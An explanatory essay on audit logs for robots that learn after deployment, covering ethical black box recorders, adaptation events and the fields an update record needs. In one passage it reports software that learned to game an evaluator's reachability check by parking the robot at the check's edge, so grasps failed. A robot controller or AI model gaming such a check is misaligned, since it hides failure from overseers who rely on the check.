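# Audit logs for robots that keep learning after deployment

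## How robots learn after deployment, and what robot recorders were built to keep

Some robots keep learning after deployment. The company that runs them collects experience from the shop floor, trains the controlling software on it and sends the updated software back to the robots, sometimes within the same day. An audit log for such a robot is a time-ordered record that lets someone other than the operator check what changed, when and why, and what the robot did differently afterwards. In 2017, roboticists proposed a flight recorder for robots, meant to explain accidents. The design suits a robot whose software stays the same, but it is harder to apply to one that keeps learning.

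### Policies, weights and checkpoints

A robot's policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes it as π(A | o), where o is the observation (camera images, a verbal instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints) and A is a short sequence of upcoming movements.

In the robots discussed here, the policy is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers that training changes, and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one moment. The same arm, with the same cameras and network design, may behave differently with a different checkpoint loaded. The outside of the robot doesn't show which checkpoint is running.

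Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a model that has already learned from web data to connect pictures with text, then train it further to produce movements. Most recent VLAs in Kadam and Parsa's survey have three to seven billion weights, though a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. Models of these sizes are too large for anyone to tell what a robot learned between two checkpoints by reading the weights. Some systems keep the larger part of the network on a remote server, so an operator can change how a robot behaves without touching the robot.

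### Learning from corrections and from results

A robot gathers experience in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. During an episode, a person may intervene by taking the controls or pushing the arm to where it should have gone. Operators often record these interventions as training data.

The simpler way to improve a working policy is to train it to imitate these corrections. The recording pairs what the robot sensed when the person stepped in (o) with the movement the person then made (a). Training adjusts the policy's weights to make that movement more probable in that situation, by raising the average of log π(a | o) over the corrected moments. A network that trains only on the latest corrections tends to lose older abilities, so engineers mix in earlier experience stored in a replay buffer.

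When a worker corrects a robot, the network receives the situation and the movement, but not the reason for the correction. A worker who pushes an arm deeper into a shelf because one box has jammed produces much the same data as one who pushes it because the robot always stops short.

Reinforcement learning works from outcomes instead. Somebody decides how to score an episode, and a second network, the value function, learns to predict from any moment how well the episode will go. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. Training then steers the policy towards actions with a high advantage. Kadam and Parsa describe one such system, RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions together. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks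 it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

Gains like that explain why an operator would retrain robots that already work. But the gains are only in what someone chose to score, and a robot scored on boxes per hour isn't penalized for swinging its arm outside the shelf. Failed attempts are also useful for training if each is labeled with how good it was, but a wrong label can teach the robot to imitate a failure. According to Kadam and Parsa, reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale, and plain fine-tuning on examples from the target robot remains the default.

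### An invented case: robot 7

In a hypothetical warehouse, ten identical robots stock shelves and share one policy. When a robot stops short or fumbles a box, a worker takes hold of its arm and corrects the movement. The robot then uploads the episode to the operator's server. The server retrains the policy on the week's corrections, mixed with older episodes from the replay buffer, and sends new weights to all ten robots at 11:00, 14:00 and 17:00.

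On Thursday, some time after the 14:00 update, robot 7 starts reaching past the shelf edge. At 14:40 its gripper strikes a worker standing beside the shelving, and a supervisor switches the robot off. The other nine robots keep working and receive the 17:00 update. Robot 7 downloads the same weights the next morning, when a technician starts it up to see what is wrong.

The 14:00 update is the suspected cause, but a knocked camera or a shelf moved over lunch could lead to robot behavior that looks much the same from the aisle.

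### Telemetry, training data and the audit log

The operator of these ten robots has plenty of data, mostly telemetry kept for running and repairing the machines: battery levels, motor temperatures, network dropouts and error codes. The technician who reads it needs it right away and can delete it once the fault is fixed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging for AI systems in general, gives telemetry as its example of continuous logging, which runs all the time rather than only when an event occurs.

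Engineers choose training data for its effect on the policy rather than for people to read. They drop blurred or repetitive episodes, cut long clips to the few useful seconds, and relabel attempts they think were scored wrongly. These are good practices, but they remove information that an outsider might later want to see.

An audit log is for people who should not have to take the operator's word. ISO/IEC defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and judging it against set criteria. Suppose a camera records a worker correcting a robot. The clip is telemetry if a technician uses it to check a sticking joint, and training data once it enters the replay buffer. An auditor also needs to know whether anyone edited or discarded the clip and which weights came out of the training run that used it, so an operator can hold terabytes of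 telemetry and training data and still have no audit log.

Different auditors might examine robot 7 for different reasons. The manufacturer's safety staff want to know by tonight whether the other nine robots will do the same. An accident investigator works more slowly and asks what happened, why, and what would prevent it next time, questions that *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adopts from air and rail practice. A market regulator wants to know whether robot 7 is still the product the manufacturer put on sale.

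Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) present a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems in *IEEE P7001*. They point out that when a court has to settle who is liable, its lawyers and expert witnesses rely on what everyone else found, and may add evidence about the company's general quality management. At the draft's higher levels, safety certifiers may need details of the contents and origin of a learning system's training data.

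One log will not serve all of these readers equally well. In aviation, according to the 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues, material from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, never for punishment or legal claims, and airlines keep their internal safety teams separate from line management for a similar reason: people talk more openly when their words cannot be used against them. A log that names the person behind every correction, such as the worker who corrected robot 3 on Tuesday, helps a court, but it may also teach staff to stop correcting robots.

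### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. The early ones recorded navigation data, the position of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls; a modern one records more than 1,000 parameters. Cars and lorries later got event data recorders. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the robot equivalent, a device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal status so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. "Ethical" refers to the people who deploy the robot. The University of Oxford's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots* explains the view of Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, that it would be irresponsible to put a social robot among people without such a recorder.

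The 2020 framework lists what the box should record for Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors: samples of camera and microphone input, motor commands and the resulting joint positions, speech and screen output, battery and network status, the robot's location and, where possible, its high-level decisions. The project also built and tested model recorders, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022).

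*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out that draft standard. It is numbered 0.1 and labelled "Request For Comments", after the way internet engineers circulate proposals. The standard allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. The recorder holds three types of record.

| Record type | How many | Contents |
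|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer, a responsible person's contact details, the recorder's own name and version; optionally the robot's version number, serial number and operator |
| Data data | One | Number of robot data records in store, dates and times of the oldest and newest, position of the next free slot |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor commands and positions, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, text commands and replies, battery and WiFi status, a decision code with a reason |

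Sensor, motor and decision fields are optional, since robots differ in what they carry. By default, the recorder might write motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. When the last slot is full, the next record overwrites the first. This follows the practice in other vehicles. A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event recorder keeps as little as 30 seconds.

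### Why overwriting assumes a fixed policy

A robot's action at time t is a = π(o), where o is its observation and π is its policy. If the policy does not change after deployment, a recorder that keeps o and a seems sufficient, because an investigator can get π from the robot later. The investigator can put the robot in a test hall, show it the same scene, and see whether it does the same thing. Older observations that the recorder has overwritten matter little, since they did not change the robot.

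The fictional case that Winfield and colleagues worked through in 2020 fits this pattern. An elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators extract 24 hours of recorder data and find that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub. Its camera and navigation data were also faulty, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping the sensors with disinfectant. The recorder data and interviews are enough for the investigation, and the investigators don't need to establish which version of the robot was in the flat.

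For robot 7, the formula needs a subscript: a = πₖ(o), where k is the policy version in force at 14:40. A recorder that meets the 2022 draft would still be useful here. Joint positions logged every two seconds could show that the arm stayed inside the shelf all morning and went past the edge after 14:00, which is more than the witnesses could establish. But the draft has no field for weights, a training run or the arrival of an update. The closest is the optional version number in the meta data record, which the draft's worked example fills with "4", for a version 4 NAO robot. There is only one meta data record, so even an operator who entered the policy version there could not record the sequence of versions. A manufacturer could instead write the version into one of the free fields in the robot data. That would be a sensible use of the current standard, but the recorder would overwrite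 the entry along with the other data when it reused that slot.

The cause may also lie outside the recorder. If Tuesday's corrections to robot 3 taught the shared policy to reach deeper, the evidence was in robot 3's recorder, which keeps only 24 hours of data and has overwritten it by Thursday afternoon. On Friday morning, robot 7 downloads newer weights, and the old ones are no longer in the warehouse. A technician who then finds nothing wrong has tested a different policy from the one running when the robot struck the worker.

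Designers are unlikely to fix this by simply adding the weights to the recorder, because of the storage they would need. At the draft's default sampling rates, a robot produces 43,200 sensor records and 8,640 camera frames a day. The frames take up about five gigabytes at the size used in the draft's example, including the text encoding it prescribes. A single checkpoint of a policy with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes.

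The draft's decision field and its interval between camera frames also suit an older kind of robot. The decision field takes a four-digit code and a reason, as in the example of a wheeled robot that turns left with the reason "obstacle detected". A VLA has no list of decisions to number, although some models write out a subtask in words before they move, and a recorder could store that. A VLA also computes new movements a few times a second, so between two recorded frames ten seconds apart it acts on dozens of images that the recorder never kept. Even with the right checkpoint, an investigator could replay the scene only roughly.

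The recorder's design is reasonable for robots that run conventional software. That software changes too, but when a robot gets two updates a year, the manufacturer's release notes and maintenance files document the changes well enough, and the 2020 framework expects investigators to collect documents as well as recorder data. Such documents are not enough when a robot gets three updates a day, built from corrections that nobody wrote up.

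### Later drafts and standards

The RoboTIPS project's list, *publications and useful links*, runs to February 2025 and shows no draft after 0.1. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) built a recorder for the mock accident in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. It logged twelve values once a second, all of them muscle signals, motor decisions or elbow measurements.

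*IEEE P7001*, which the IEEE has since adopted as standard 7001-2021, grades recorders on a scale. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a recording device, level 2 a purpose-built data logger, level 3 one that meets an existing standard, and level 4 one that also stores the reasons for high-level decisions. Higher levels give a fuller account of each decision, which is separate from a history of the system that made it. *IEEE P7001* lists "continually learning" systems among those where transparency might be very hard to design in.

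The newer work on logging comes from general AI standards and comes closer to covering robots that keep learning. The ISO/IEC draft has a clause on model drift as a trigger for logging and another on logging the development of machine-learning models for auditability. It lists snapshots of "model state" among the things a log can include, and it calls for safeguards against harmful drift where continuous learning is feasible. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists the information each entry must carry: error codes and messages, the steps taken to handle an error, timestamps, component identifiers and user IDs. A manufacturer could choose to use a component identifier to name a policy version.

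The European companion draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* of May 2026, defines an event as any change of state. On an ordinary reading that covers new weights, although the draft's own examples are changes in sensor values, performance, security status and stored data. It includes a clause on events that indicate a potential "substantial modification", a legal term for certain changes after a product goes on sale. Unlike the overwriting recorder, where harm could be irreversible, the draft bases how long logs must be kept on the time needed to identify and attribute the harm, regardless of storage size.

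Even so, CEN explains traceability under the EU's AI Act as the ability to verify from the logs that a system's operation conformed to "the version placed on the market". For robot 7, that version would be a policy that dozens of updates had replaced before Thursday. How much an auditor can learn from the comparison depends on records of the versions in between. Neither standard was finished in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international one had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

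## What counts as a learning event

An operator has to decide what counts as a new version before logging the versions between the policy the robot was sold with and the one running when the robot struck the worker. The 14:00 update to robot 7 is an easy case, since new weights arrived from a server at a known time. But a robot may also act differently without any change to its weights, when software adds a sentence to its notes or when the robot raises its estimate of how slippery the floor is. CEN's draft would count any change of state as an event, which for some walking robots would mean ten events a second.

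### A process, a change and an ability

People use "learning" to mean a process, a change inside the machine, or a new ability, so a log needs a separate term for each.

A learning cycle starts with collecting experience, continues through training and checks, and ends with a decision on whether to use the changed policy, memory or skill. The warehouse server completes three cycles on a normal day.

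An adaptation event is a single change to a robot's stored state, made during deployment, that makes the robot act differently in the same situation. The formula for robot 7, a = πₖ(o), includes only the policy version as stored state. A broader formula is a = f(o, s), where o is the raw sensor readings and any instruction, and s is everything the software keeps from one moment to the next, including weights, notes, code, settings and running estimates. An adaptation event replaces s with s′ such that f(o, s′) differs from f(o, s) for at least one o the robot could meet. If the policy chooses partly at random, the probabilities of its movements must differ instead. If only o changes, the robot may act differently, but it has not adapted.

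Skill acquisition means that the robot passes a stated test of a task that it could not pass before. The 14:00 update completed a learning cycle and was very probably an adaptation event. Nobody tested robot 7, so it is unknown whether it could do anything after the update that it could not do before.

### One without the others

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a learning process ran and changed a robot's software without giving the robot the intended ability. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, spent 123 rounds over several weeks trying to improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge in about fifteen steps. In each round, the robot made its attempts, an evaluator judged every step, and an agent proposed new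 code or asked for an additional perception or planning model. The robot used new code only after the code passed tests in simulation. The robot never completed the fridge task.

Many of these learning cycles ended in rejection. For much of the run, new code had to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures it targeted. Often there were only one or two recordings, and code that fixed one of two was rejected. A rejected proposal still completes a learning cycle, with experience, a candidate, a test and a decision, but it leaves the robot unchanged.

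Other changes were deployed but did not help. In round 118 the system accepted a new way of grasping after it beat the old one in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes. The robot then grasped differently, but five more rounds passed without a task success because nearly every attempt failed at a step before the grasp. The change might count as a new skill on a test of grasping but not on a test of the fridge task, so a log entry for a new skill has to include the test used.

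Wang also describes eleven external models that an agent installed in the final rounds but that the robot's code never called. The new files could not change how the robot moved in response to any observation, so the installation was not an adaptation event. An auditor who counted new files would wrongly conclude that the robot had learned a great deal.

A robot can also have a skill installed. Suppose the warehouse buys an eleventh robot and loads the current checkpoint before its first shift. It can stock shelves that morning because workers corrected the other ten, although it has gone through no learning cycle and has not changed since it started work. The skill can also come from simulated robots. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a walking policy entirely in simulation, in little more than a day on a desktop computer, and loaded it onto the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged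 robot. The A1 then walked across uneven foam, where the manufacturer's own controller had failed. A log kept on the A1 would contain one installation, and the history of the policy's training would be on the desktop computer.

### Where a robot can change

A robot's learning can show up in at least six places, the most obvious being its weights. The table's examples come from the invented warehouse.

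| Place | Example | How long it usually lasts | New main checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The 14:00 update | Until the next update | Yes |
| Add-on adapter | A small extra network for the aisle with shrink-wrapped boxes | Until someone removes it | No |
| Written notes and memories | "Tall boxes jam on the left side" | Until someone edits them | No |
| Skill code | A new program for opening a cage door | Until new code replaces it | No |
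| Calibration and settings | A camera offset corrected by 8 millimeters | Until the next calibration | No |
| Fast internal estimate | The weight of the box in the gripper | From under a second to one episode | No |

An adapter is a small network that engineers train on top of a larger one. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) adds one to a policy that copies reference movements, so that the policy can handle different physical conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related method, RWLA, which fine-tunes a copy of the policy on retrieved demonstrations when the robot must work in a new scene. The original checkpoint can then stay unchanged on disk while the copy controls the arm.

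In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the language model is frozen and only written text may change. The software keeps a change only after running it successfully in a physics simulator. Under a fixed budget of requests, the agent mainly learned to use fewer requests, so the text depends on the particular software that carries them out. The same text could therefore have a different effect after a software update, so its log entry should record the versions of both the text and the software.

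Settings are easy to overlook because they are small. In Wang's system, a skill could have several versions, and the software recalculated which one to use after every round, so the robot could switch to a different program without anyone writing new code.

### Rapid motor adaptation

A legged robot that steps onto a slippery floor has a fraction of a second to change how it walks, too little time to train anything. Kumar and colleagues solved this by doing all the training beforehand in simulation. One network took 17 numbers that a real robot cannot measure directly, including its load, the strength of each motor and the friction underfoot, and compressed them into eight numbers, called z. The walking policy learned to choose the next movement from z, the state of the body and the previous movement.

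They then trained a second network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate z from what a real robot does know, namely the last 50 body states x and movements a:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀ … xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀ … aₜ₋₁)

This is possible because a leg never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground. The 50 steps cover half a second. On the real A1, the module updates ẑ about ten times a second, while the policy runs a hundred times a second and uses the latest value. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

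In one test the team poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot started to slip after about two seconds. The two plotted components of ẑ then shifted, the gait recovered, and the components kept their new values while the floor was still slippery. The robot crossed the patch in 90% of runs. In a broader simulated test with changing conditions, it succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the module and 52.1% without it.

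*Physical AI* classes this as conditional inference rather than online learning of new parameters. That describes the mechanism correctly, since the policy only selects among responses it already had. But given the same body state and previous movement, the robot steps differently when ẑ indicates oil than when it indicates dry concrete, so each refresh that changes the next step fits the definition of an adaptation event. An eight-hour shift can include up to 288,000 of these events, and half a second on a dry floor replaces all the history behind the latest one.

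A successor, *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), makes the estimates readable by having a module estimate physical quantities, such as the range of each joint and the extra weight on the trunk, within about 0.4 seconds. The walking policy is again frozen. In tests on a real Unitree Go2 robot, with ten trials per condition, the robot carried a 5-kilogram load successfully in five trials with adaptation and none without. With one front leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, it succeeded in eight trials with adaptation and two without. At 10% of the range, it succeeded in three with adaptation and none without, so a quick estimate does not guarantee that the robot stays on its feet.

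If the log shows that the estimated load rose to 5 kilograms just before a fall, an investigator can compare that with what the robot was carrying. However, an investigator can't interpret the eight numbers in ẑ, which have no units or names, without the policy trained alongside them. Li and colleagues also built a version with unnamed numbers, but chose the readable one for the real robot because they could inspect its estimates during trials.

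Some newer policies have no separate estimate. *DexFormer* (2026) trains a single network on the recent history of many kinds of robotic hands, and the network implicitly infers which kind it is controlling. No variable in the network corresponds to "the load" or "the floor", so a recorder could keep only the history itself.

### Lessons and skills that change while the weights stay fixed

Other systems make lasting changes without changing the weights. *RoboDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a frozen robot policy with a frozen vision-language model called the Doctor. The policy proposes the next 32 small movements, and the Doctor either allows up to 16 of them or substitutes a correction of one to five steps. The Doctor also records lessons, each with the evidence that prompted it, the method tried and the result, and uses them in later episodes. One lesson is to line up the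 mouth of a bottle with the rim of a cup before tilting the bottle further.

If a new lesson's required fields are in order, the software appends it. If the lesson revises an earlier one, the software also removes the old one. If the fields are not in order, the software leaves the memory unchanged. Each accepted change raises the document's version number and saves a snapshot. The check covers only the form of a lesson, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong diagnosis can pass it and influence later decisions. After a replacement, the current document no longer contains the old lesson, so an auditor also needs the earlier snapshots. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for robot agents that avoids this problem by appending the new record and marking which one it supersedes.

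The largest change in RoboDoctor may be a setting that can give the Doctor control of all movement. After three warm-up episodes, the software averages the scores. If the average is below 0.30, the Doctor takes over for the rest of the run and the policy no longer proposes anything.

On 54 simulated tasks, the overall score was 49.74 in the warm-up stage and 57.10 afterwards. Scores rose on 24 tasks, fell on 20 and stayed the same on 10. The score for aligning blocks rose from 0 to 100, while the score for playing a xylophone fell from 100 to 50. These results suggest that a robot's behavior can change a great deal, for better or worse, while its weights stay fixed. They are only weak evidence that the lessons helped, because the team selected the best-scoring results from several runs after seeing the scores, and the stages also differed in who controlled the arm.

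*ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its system lets a coding agent program a humanoid robot and keeps a workspace of notes and executable skills. After a set of runs, a second model, the improver (I), reads the recordings (T) and feedback (f) and revises the workspace (W): W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = I(Wₖ, Tₖ, fₖ). In simulation, sixteen copies of the agent worked through the same 100 navigation tasks ten times, and the improver merged their experience into one shared workspace. The success rate rose from 72% to 98% on one set of tasks and from 65% to 89% on another.

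Because the tasks repeated exactly and the agents could save earlier sequences of actions, some of this improvement may come from memorized routes. Results were weaker in a separate test, in which the agent explored a building to answer questions. After 17 revisions, with the workspace frozen and the same low reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 74.8% on one benchmark. On the other, accuracy barely rose, from 64.8% to 64.9%, but the agent clearly acted differently, needing about a quarter fewer steps.

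Success on the navigation test rose by 26 percentage points between the first and last passes, but the checkpoints did not change. RoboDoctor's checkpoints also stay the same when it learns a new lesson. A log that covers only weights would be accurate for both systems but would omit everything they learned.

### Hard cases

Ordinary feedback control seems easy to exclude. The lowest layer of the A1's software turns a desired joint position into a motor force, using a fixed multiplier of 55 on the position error and another of 0.8 on the joint's speed. Pushing the leg changes the force but not the multipliers, so it is not an adaptation event, whereas changing the 55 to 60 would be.

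Yet many industrial controllers also keep a running total of past errors and correct more strongly as it grows. That total is stored state, and it changes how the machine responds to the same reading. Kumar and colleagues compare their adaptation module to a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. It is hard to find a principled reason to count the module's estimate, ẑ, as adaptation but not the running total. It is easier to establish how long a change lasts than whether it counts as learning.

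A model's written explanations are not enough to establish whether a learning event occurred either. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra choose a simulated robot's movements directly. The model's weights were fixed, and it had no memory between episodes. In one experiment, they reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining this to the model, which then succeeded on four of eight layouts that it had solved before. One of the four required the robot to pick up a pair of scissors. After its fourth call, the model wrote that its "forward/back estimate was reversed" and asked to move back across the table. The software rejected that movement as out of reach, but after further corrections the robot lifted the scissors on the nineteenth call.

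This note does not prove that an adaptation event took place, although it reads like a record of learning. Zhang and colleagues caution that notes alone do not distinguish adaptation from ordinary closed-loop control, in which a controller keeps correcting whatever error it currently detects. The camera image before the fifth call showed the near edge of the table, and a model with no memory of the earlier calls might also have turned back. The permitted coordinate ranges in the model's instructions were also reversed, which may have given it a hint. One test based on the definition would be to show the model the same images with and without its earlier notes and check whether it chooses a different movement. The team did not run that comparison. The note is still worth keeping as something the model wrote.

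Rejecting an update and rolling one back may leave the robot with the same version, but they need different log entries. The robot never ran the rejected update, but it did run the one that was rolled back, perhaps for hours, and then changed again. A rollback is therefore an adaptation event, even though it involves no learning and may remove an ability. It also may not fully restore the robot's earlier state. If an operator reloads Wednesday's weights but leaves the notes written on Thursday, the robot runs a combination that nobody has tested. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes checking before an upgrade whether rollback would still work afterward. In its approach, new modules first run in "shadow", alongside the active ones but without control of the robot. A module in shadow doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the adaptation event occurs when the module is activated.

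The time an update is released can also be misleading, because a robot may start using it later. In the design by Wang and colleagues, a robot in the middle of a mission keeps its old configuration until its next mission. Two robots with the same update available could therefore be running different versions at the same time.

A change to the reward affects the robot's behavior with a delay. If the operator of robot 7 starts to score boxes per hour more generously, the arm moves exactly as before until the next training run. The change is part of a learning cycle and not yet an adaptation event, but it may explain many later adaptation events. In the fridge experiment, the evaluator judged whether an object was reachable by drawing a sphere around the base of the arm. The software learned to park the robot within a millimeter of the sphere's surface, and the grasps that followed could not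 reach the object. During that experiment, people made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and instructions, about twice the number of skill changes the system accepted. A log that recorded only accepted changes would omit most of the human influence on what the robot learned.

Replacing the perception model, which turns camera images into labeled objects, takes effect immediately and is an adaptation event because o stands for the raw image. If o stood for the list of detected objects, the same replacement would look like a change in the world, and an operator could leave it out of the log.

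If someone moves a shelf over lunch, Robot 7 may perform worse, or fail a test that it passed in the morning, even though the robot itself has not changed. A drop in performance is therefore not evidence of an adaptation event. If the robot then updates its stored map, that update is an adaptation event.

### What to log, summarize and leave out

A workable rule is to log a separate entry for every change made during deployment to stored state that outlasts the episode and that the robot's control software can read. This covers changes to weights, adapters, notes, skill code, calibration and settings, as well as rollbacks. A change to a file should be logged even if it has no known effect on behavior, because nobody can test every possible observation to prove that a new note has no effect. Rejected candidate updates and changes to rewards or evaluators also get their own entries, since they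 are part of learning cycles and help explain later changes.

The audit log includes a summary of any state that disappears by the end of the episode. For a fast estimate, the summary could give its range, its largest jump, and the version of the module that produced it. Ordinary responses to sensor readings belong in the telemetry instead, as does the footage that shows a moved shelf. For robot 7 on Thursday, the audit log would have separate entries for the 11:00 and 14:00 weights and for any recalibration of the camera over lunch, one summary for each attempt to place a box, and nothing for the changing forces in the arm.

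The strongest objection is that the operator decides when an episode ends. A warehouse robot handles a new box every minute or so, but a security robot might patrol for a month without a reset, and a policy that draws on a long history could change considerably in that time. An operator who called the month one episode could log only a single summary of it. It would help to set a time limit, for example by treating anything that has lasted an hour as permanent, because an auditor could check it even though the choice of an hour is arbitrary.

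A time limit does not help with harm that happens quickly. A wrong load estimate can topple a robot in less than a second, and a summary of the episode may not show which value the policy was using when the robot fell. After a fall, collision or emergency stop, the detailed values from the preceding seconds therefore need to be saved before the recorder overwrites them. This still misses bad estimates that nobody noticed at the time, but recording every value all day has its own drawbacks.

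## What a record of a policy update must contain

The robots in the invented warehouse get three updates a day, which is slow by the standards of current research. In January 2026 the robot maker AgiBot presented SOP (scalable online post-training), which retrains a fleet's shared policy while the robots are working. *SOP* (Pan, Feng et al., 2026) describes the process in enough detail to work out what an operator would have to record to explain a single update.

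### From an episode to new weights

Each robot stores its camera frames and joint readings locally until the episode ends. It then uploads the episode to cloud storage and posts a notice to a message queue. If a person took control during the episode, the upload includes that intervention. In the cloud, a training program called the learner reads the notices, fetches the episodes and adds an entry for every frame to an index. At each training step, it draws a batch of frames from both the fleet's new episodes and a fixed set of older human demonstrations, then adjusts the weights slightly.

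The learner publishes new weights every 25 steps. It trains the parts of the VLA that handle vision and movement and leaves the language part frozen, which keeps the package to about 780 megabytes. The robots receive it within seconds to tens of seconds, but a robot in the middle of an episode finishes that episode with the old version. Pan and colleagues chose this rule so that no recorded episode mixes two policies. It also lets an auditor trace each episode to a single version, provided that someone records which one. The published loop has no test or approval step between the learner and the robots.

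In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes for three hours while people corrected them. The policy they shared then succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. In a separate grocery test, one robot took 174 minutes to bring the policy to 80% success, and four robots took 72 minutes. Three hours of this training raised a weaker starting policy's success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas 80 extra hours of human demonstrations raised it only from 58% to 61%. The grocery results are somewhat inflated because about 70% of the test objects also appeared in a typical training session.

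### Why a list of episodes is not enough

SOP durably stores every uploaded episode, so an auditor could get a full list of the episodes that arrived before an update, with all their images. The auditor could still be unable to work out how the new weights came about, because of how the learner picks its data.

The learner gives each task an equal weight. Within a task it divides its draws between new episodes and old demonstrations according to its recent losses. A loss is a number for how badly the policy's output matches the recorded movements. If L_new and L_old are the average losses on new and old data over the last 200 steps, the share of new data is

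share = exp(α · L_new) / (exp(α · L_new) + exp(L_old))

where α is a constant above 1 that favors new data. The learner then limits the share to between 0.2 and 0.8, so it never drops either source entirely.

Suppose α is 2 and the loss on old data averages 0.75. New episodes make up 74% of the draws when the loss on new data averages 0.9, but only 51% once training has reduced that loss to 0.4. The losses depend on the weights during the previous 200 steps, and those weights depend on earlier batches, which the learner drew partly at random. The mix of data at any step therefore depends on the whole run up to that point.

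Upload order also matters. The learner can draw only on episodes that have already arrived. In a run of 1,000 steps, an episode available from the start therefore has about ten times as many chances to be selected as one that arrives 100 steps before the end. If robot 3's wireless connection drops for twenty minutes, the same corrections reach the server later and produce a different policy, even though the list of episodes is identical.

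The missing information takes up little space. The two loss windows come to 400 numbers per task. But the learner keeps its index, including the sampling weights, in memory, so it is lost when the program stops unless the operator saves it. A simpler option is to record which frames went into each batch. For batches of 256 frames, that takes about two megabytes per thousand steps, and an auditor would not have to trust that a rerun of the sampler matched the original.

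### Later fleets

A few months later, AgiBot researchers extended SOP in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train one policy on eight tasks with 16 robots. After four hours the policy reached an average score of 0.95. On four long tasks, such as brewing tea, it averaged 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. In the long-task scores, a step completed clumsily or on a second try counts for half.

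The system's coordinator program commits a series of numbered snapshots, each defining which episodes are available for training, and all the training machines must agree on the snapshot before each step. If the log records the snapshot number for every step, an auditor can tell which episodes the learner could have used and from when, but not which ones it drew. The system guarantees that each episode arrives at least once. Such guarantees generally allow duplicates, so every episode needs its own identifier. In an eight-hour run, Wang and colleagues measured a median of 41 seconds for an episode to reach the learner and 38 seconds for new weights to reach a robot.

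In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), people correct the robots only during initial training. After that, operators reset the scene and mark each episode as a success or a failure, and the policy learns to imitate the successes. When an episode fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the successful episodes for similar moments. It then samples those moments more often in training. This extra priority shrinks by 12% with each later search that finds a match, so about 28% of it remains after ten such searches.

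Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. With a smaller fleet of 16, success was 86.7% with the failure search and 64.2% when the learner drew evenly from the successes. The robots kept collecting data during training, so the two policies did not learn from identical episodes, but the gap suggests that which data the learner draws can have a large effect on success.

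Failed episodes influence the new policy even though none of their movements enter the training data, so the record must list them along with the episodes the policy imitated. Operators' success and failure labels also replace corrections as the main human influence, so the record must include who assigned them.

The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* meets another requirement well by labelling each set of movements it sends out with the policy version, the robot's station, the episode and the step. But a fault can destroy the episode in progress or, in some cases, finished episodes that have not yet reached the learner, and training continues without them. In one working day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes and had 30 faults. An auditor should therefore look for a list of the episodes the learner received, since the robots' own lists may be longer.

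### The fields of an update record

To find out why a robot reached past a shelf, an investigator has to trace the movement back to the policy version the robot was running, then to the training run that produced that version, the data used in the run, and the people who produced the data. The record needs a separate entry for each of these steps.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Parent and new version, each with a hash | Which weights did the update replace, and which did it introduce? |
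| Data identifiers and order of arrival | Which episodes could the learner use, and from when? |
| Sampler state, or the draws themselves | How heavily did each episode count? |
| Random seeds | Which random choices did the training program make? |
| Code and settings | What procedure turned the data into weights? |
| Corrections and labels, with the person responsible | Who showed the robot what to do, or judged how well it did? |
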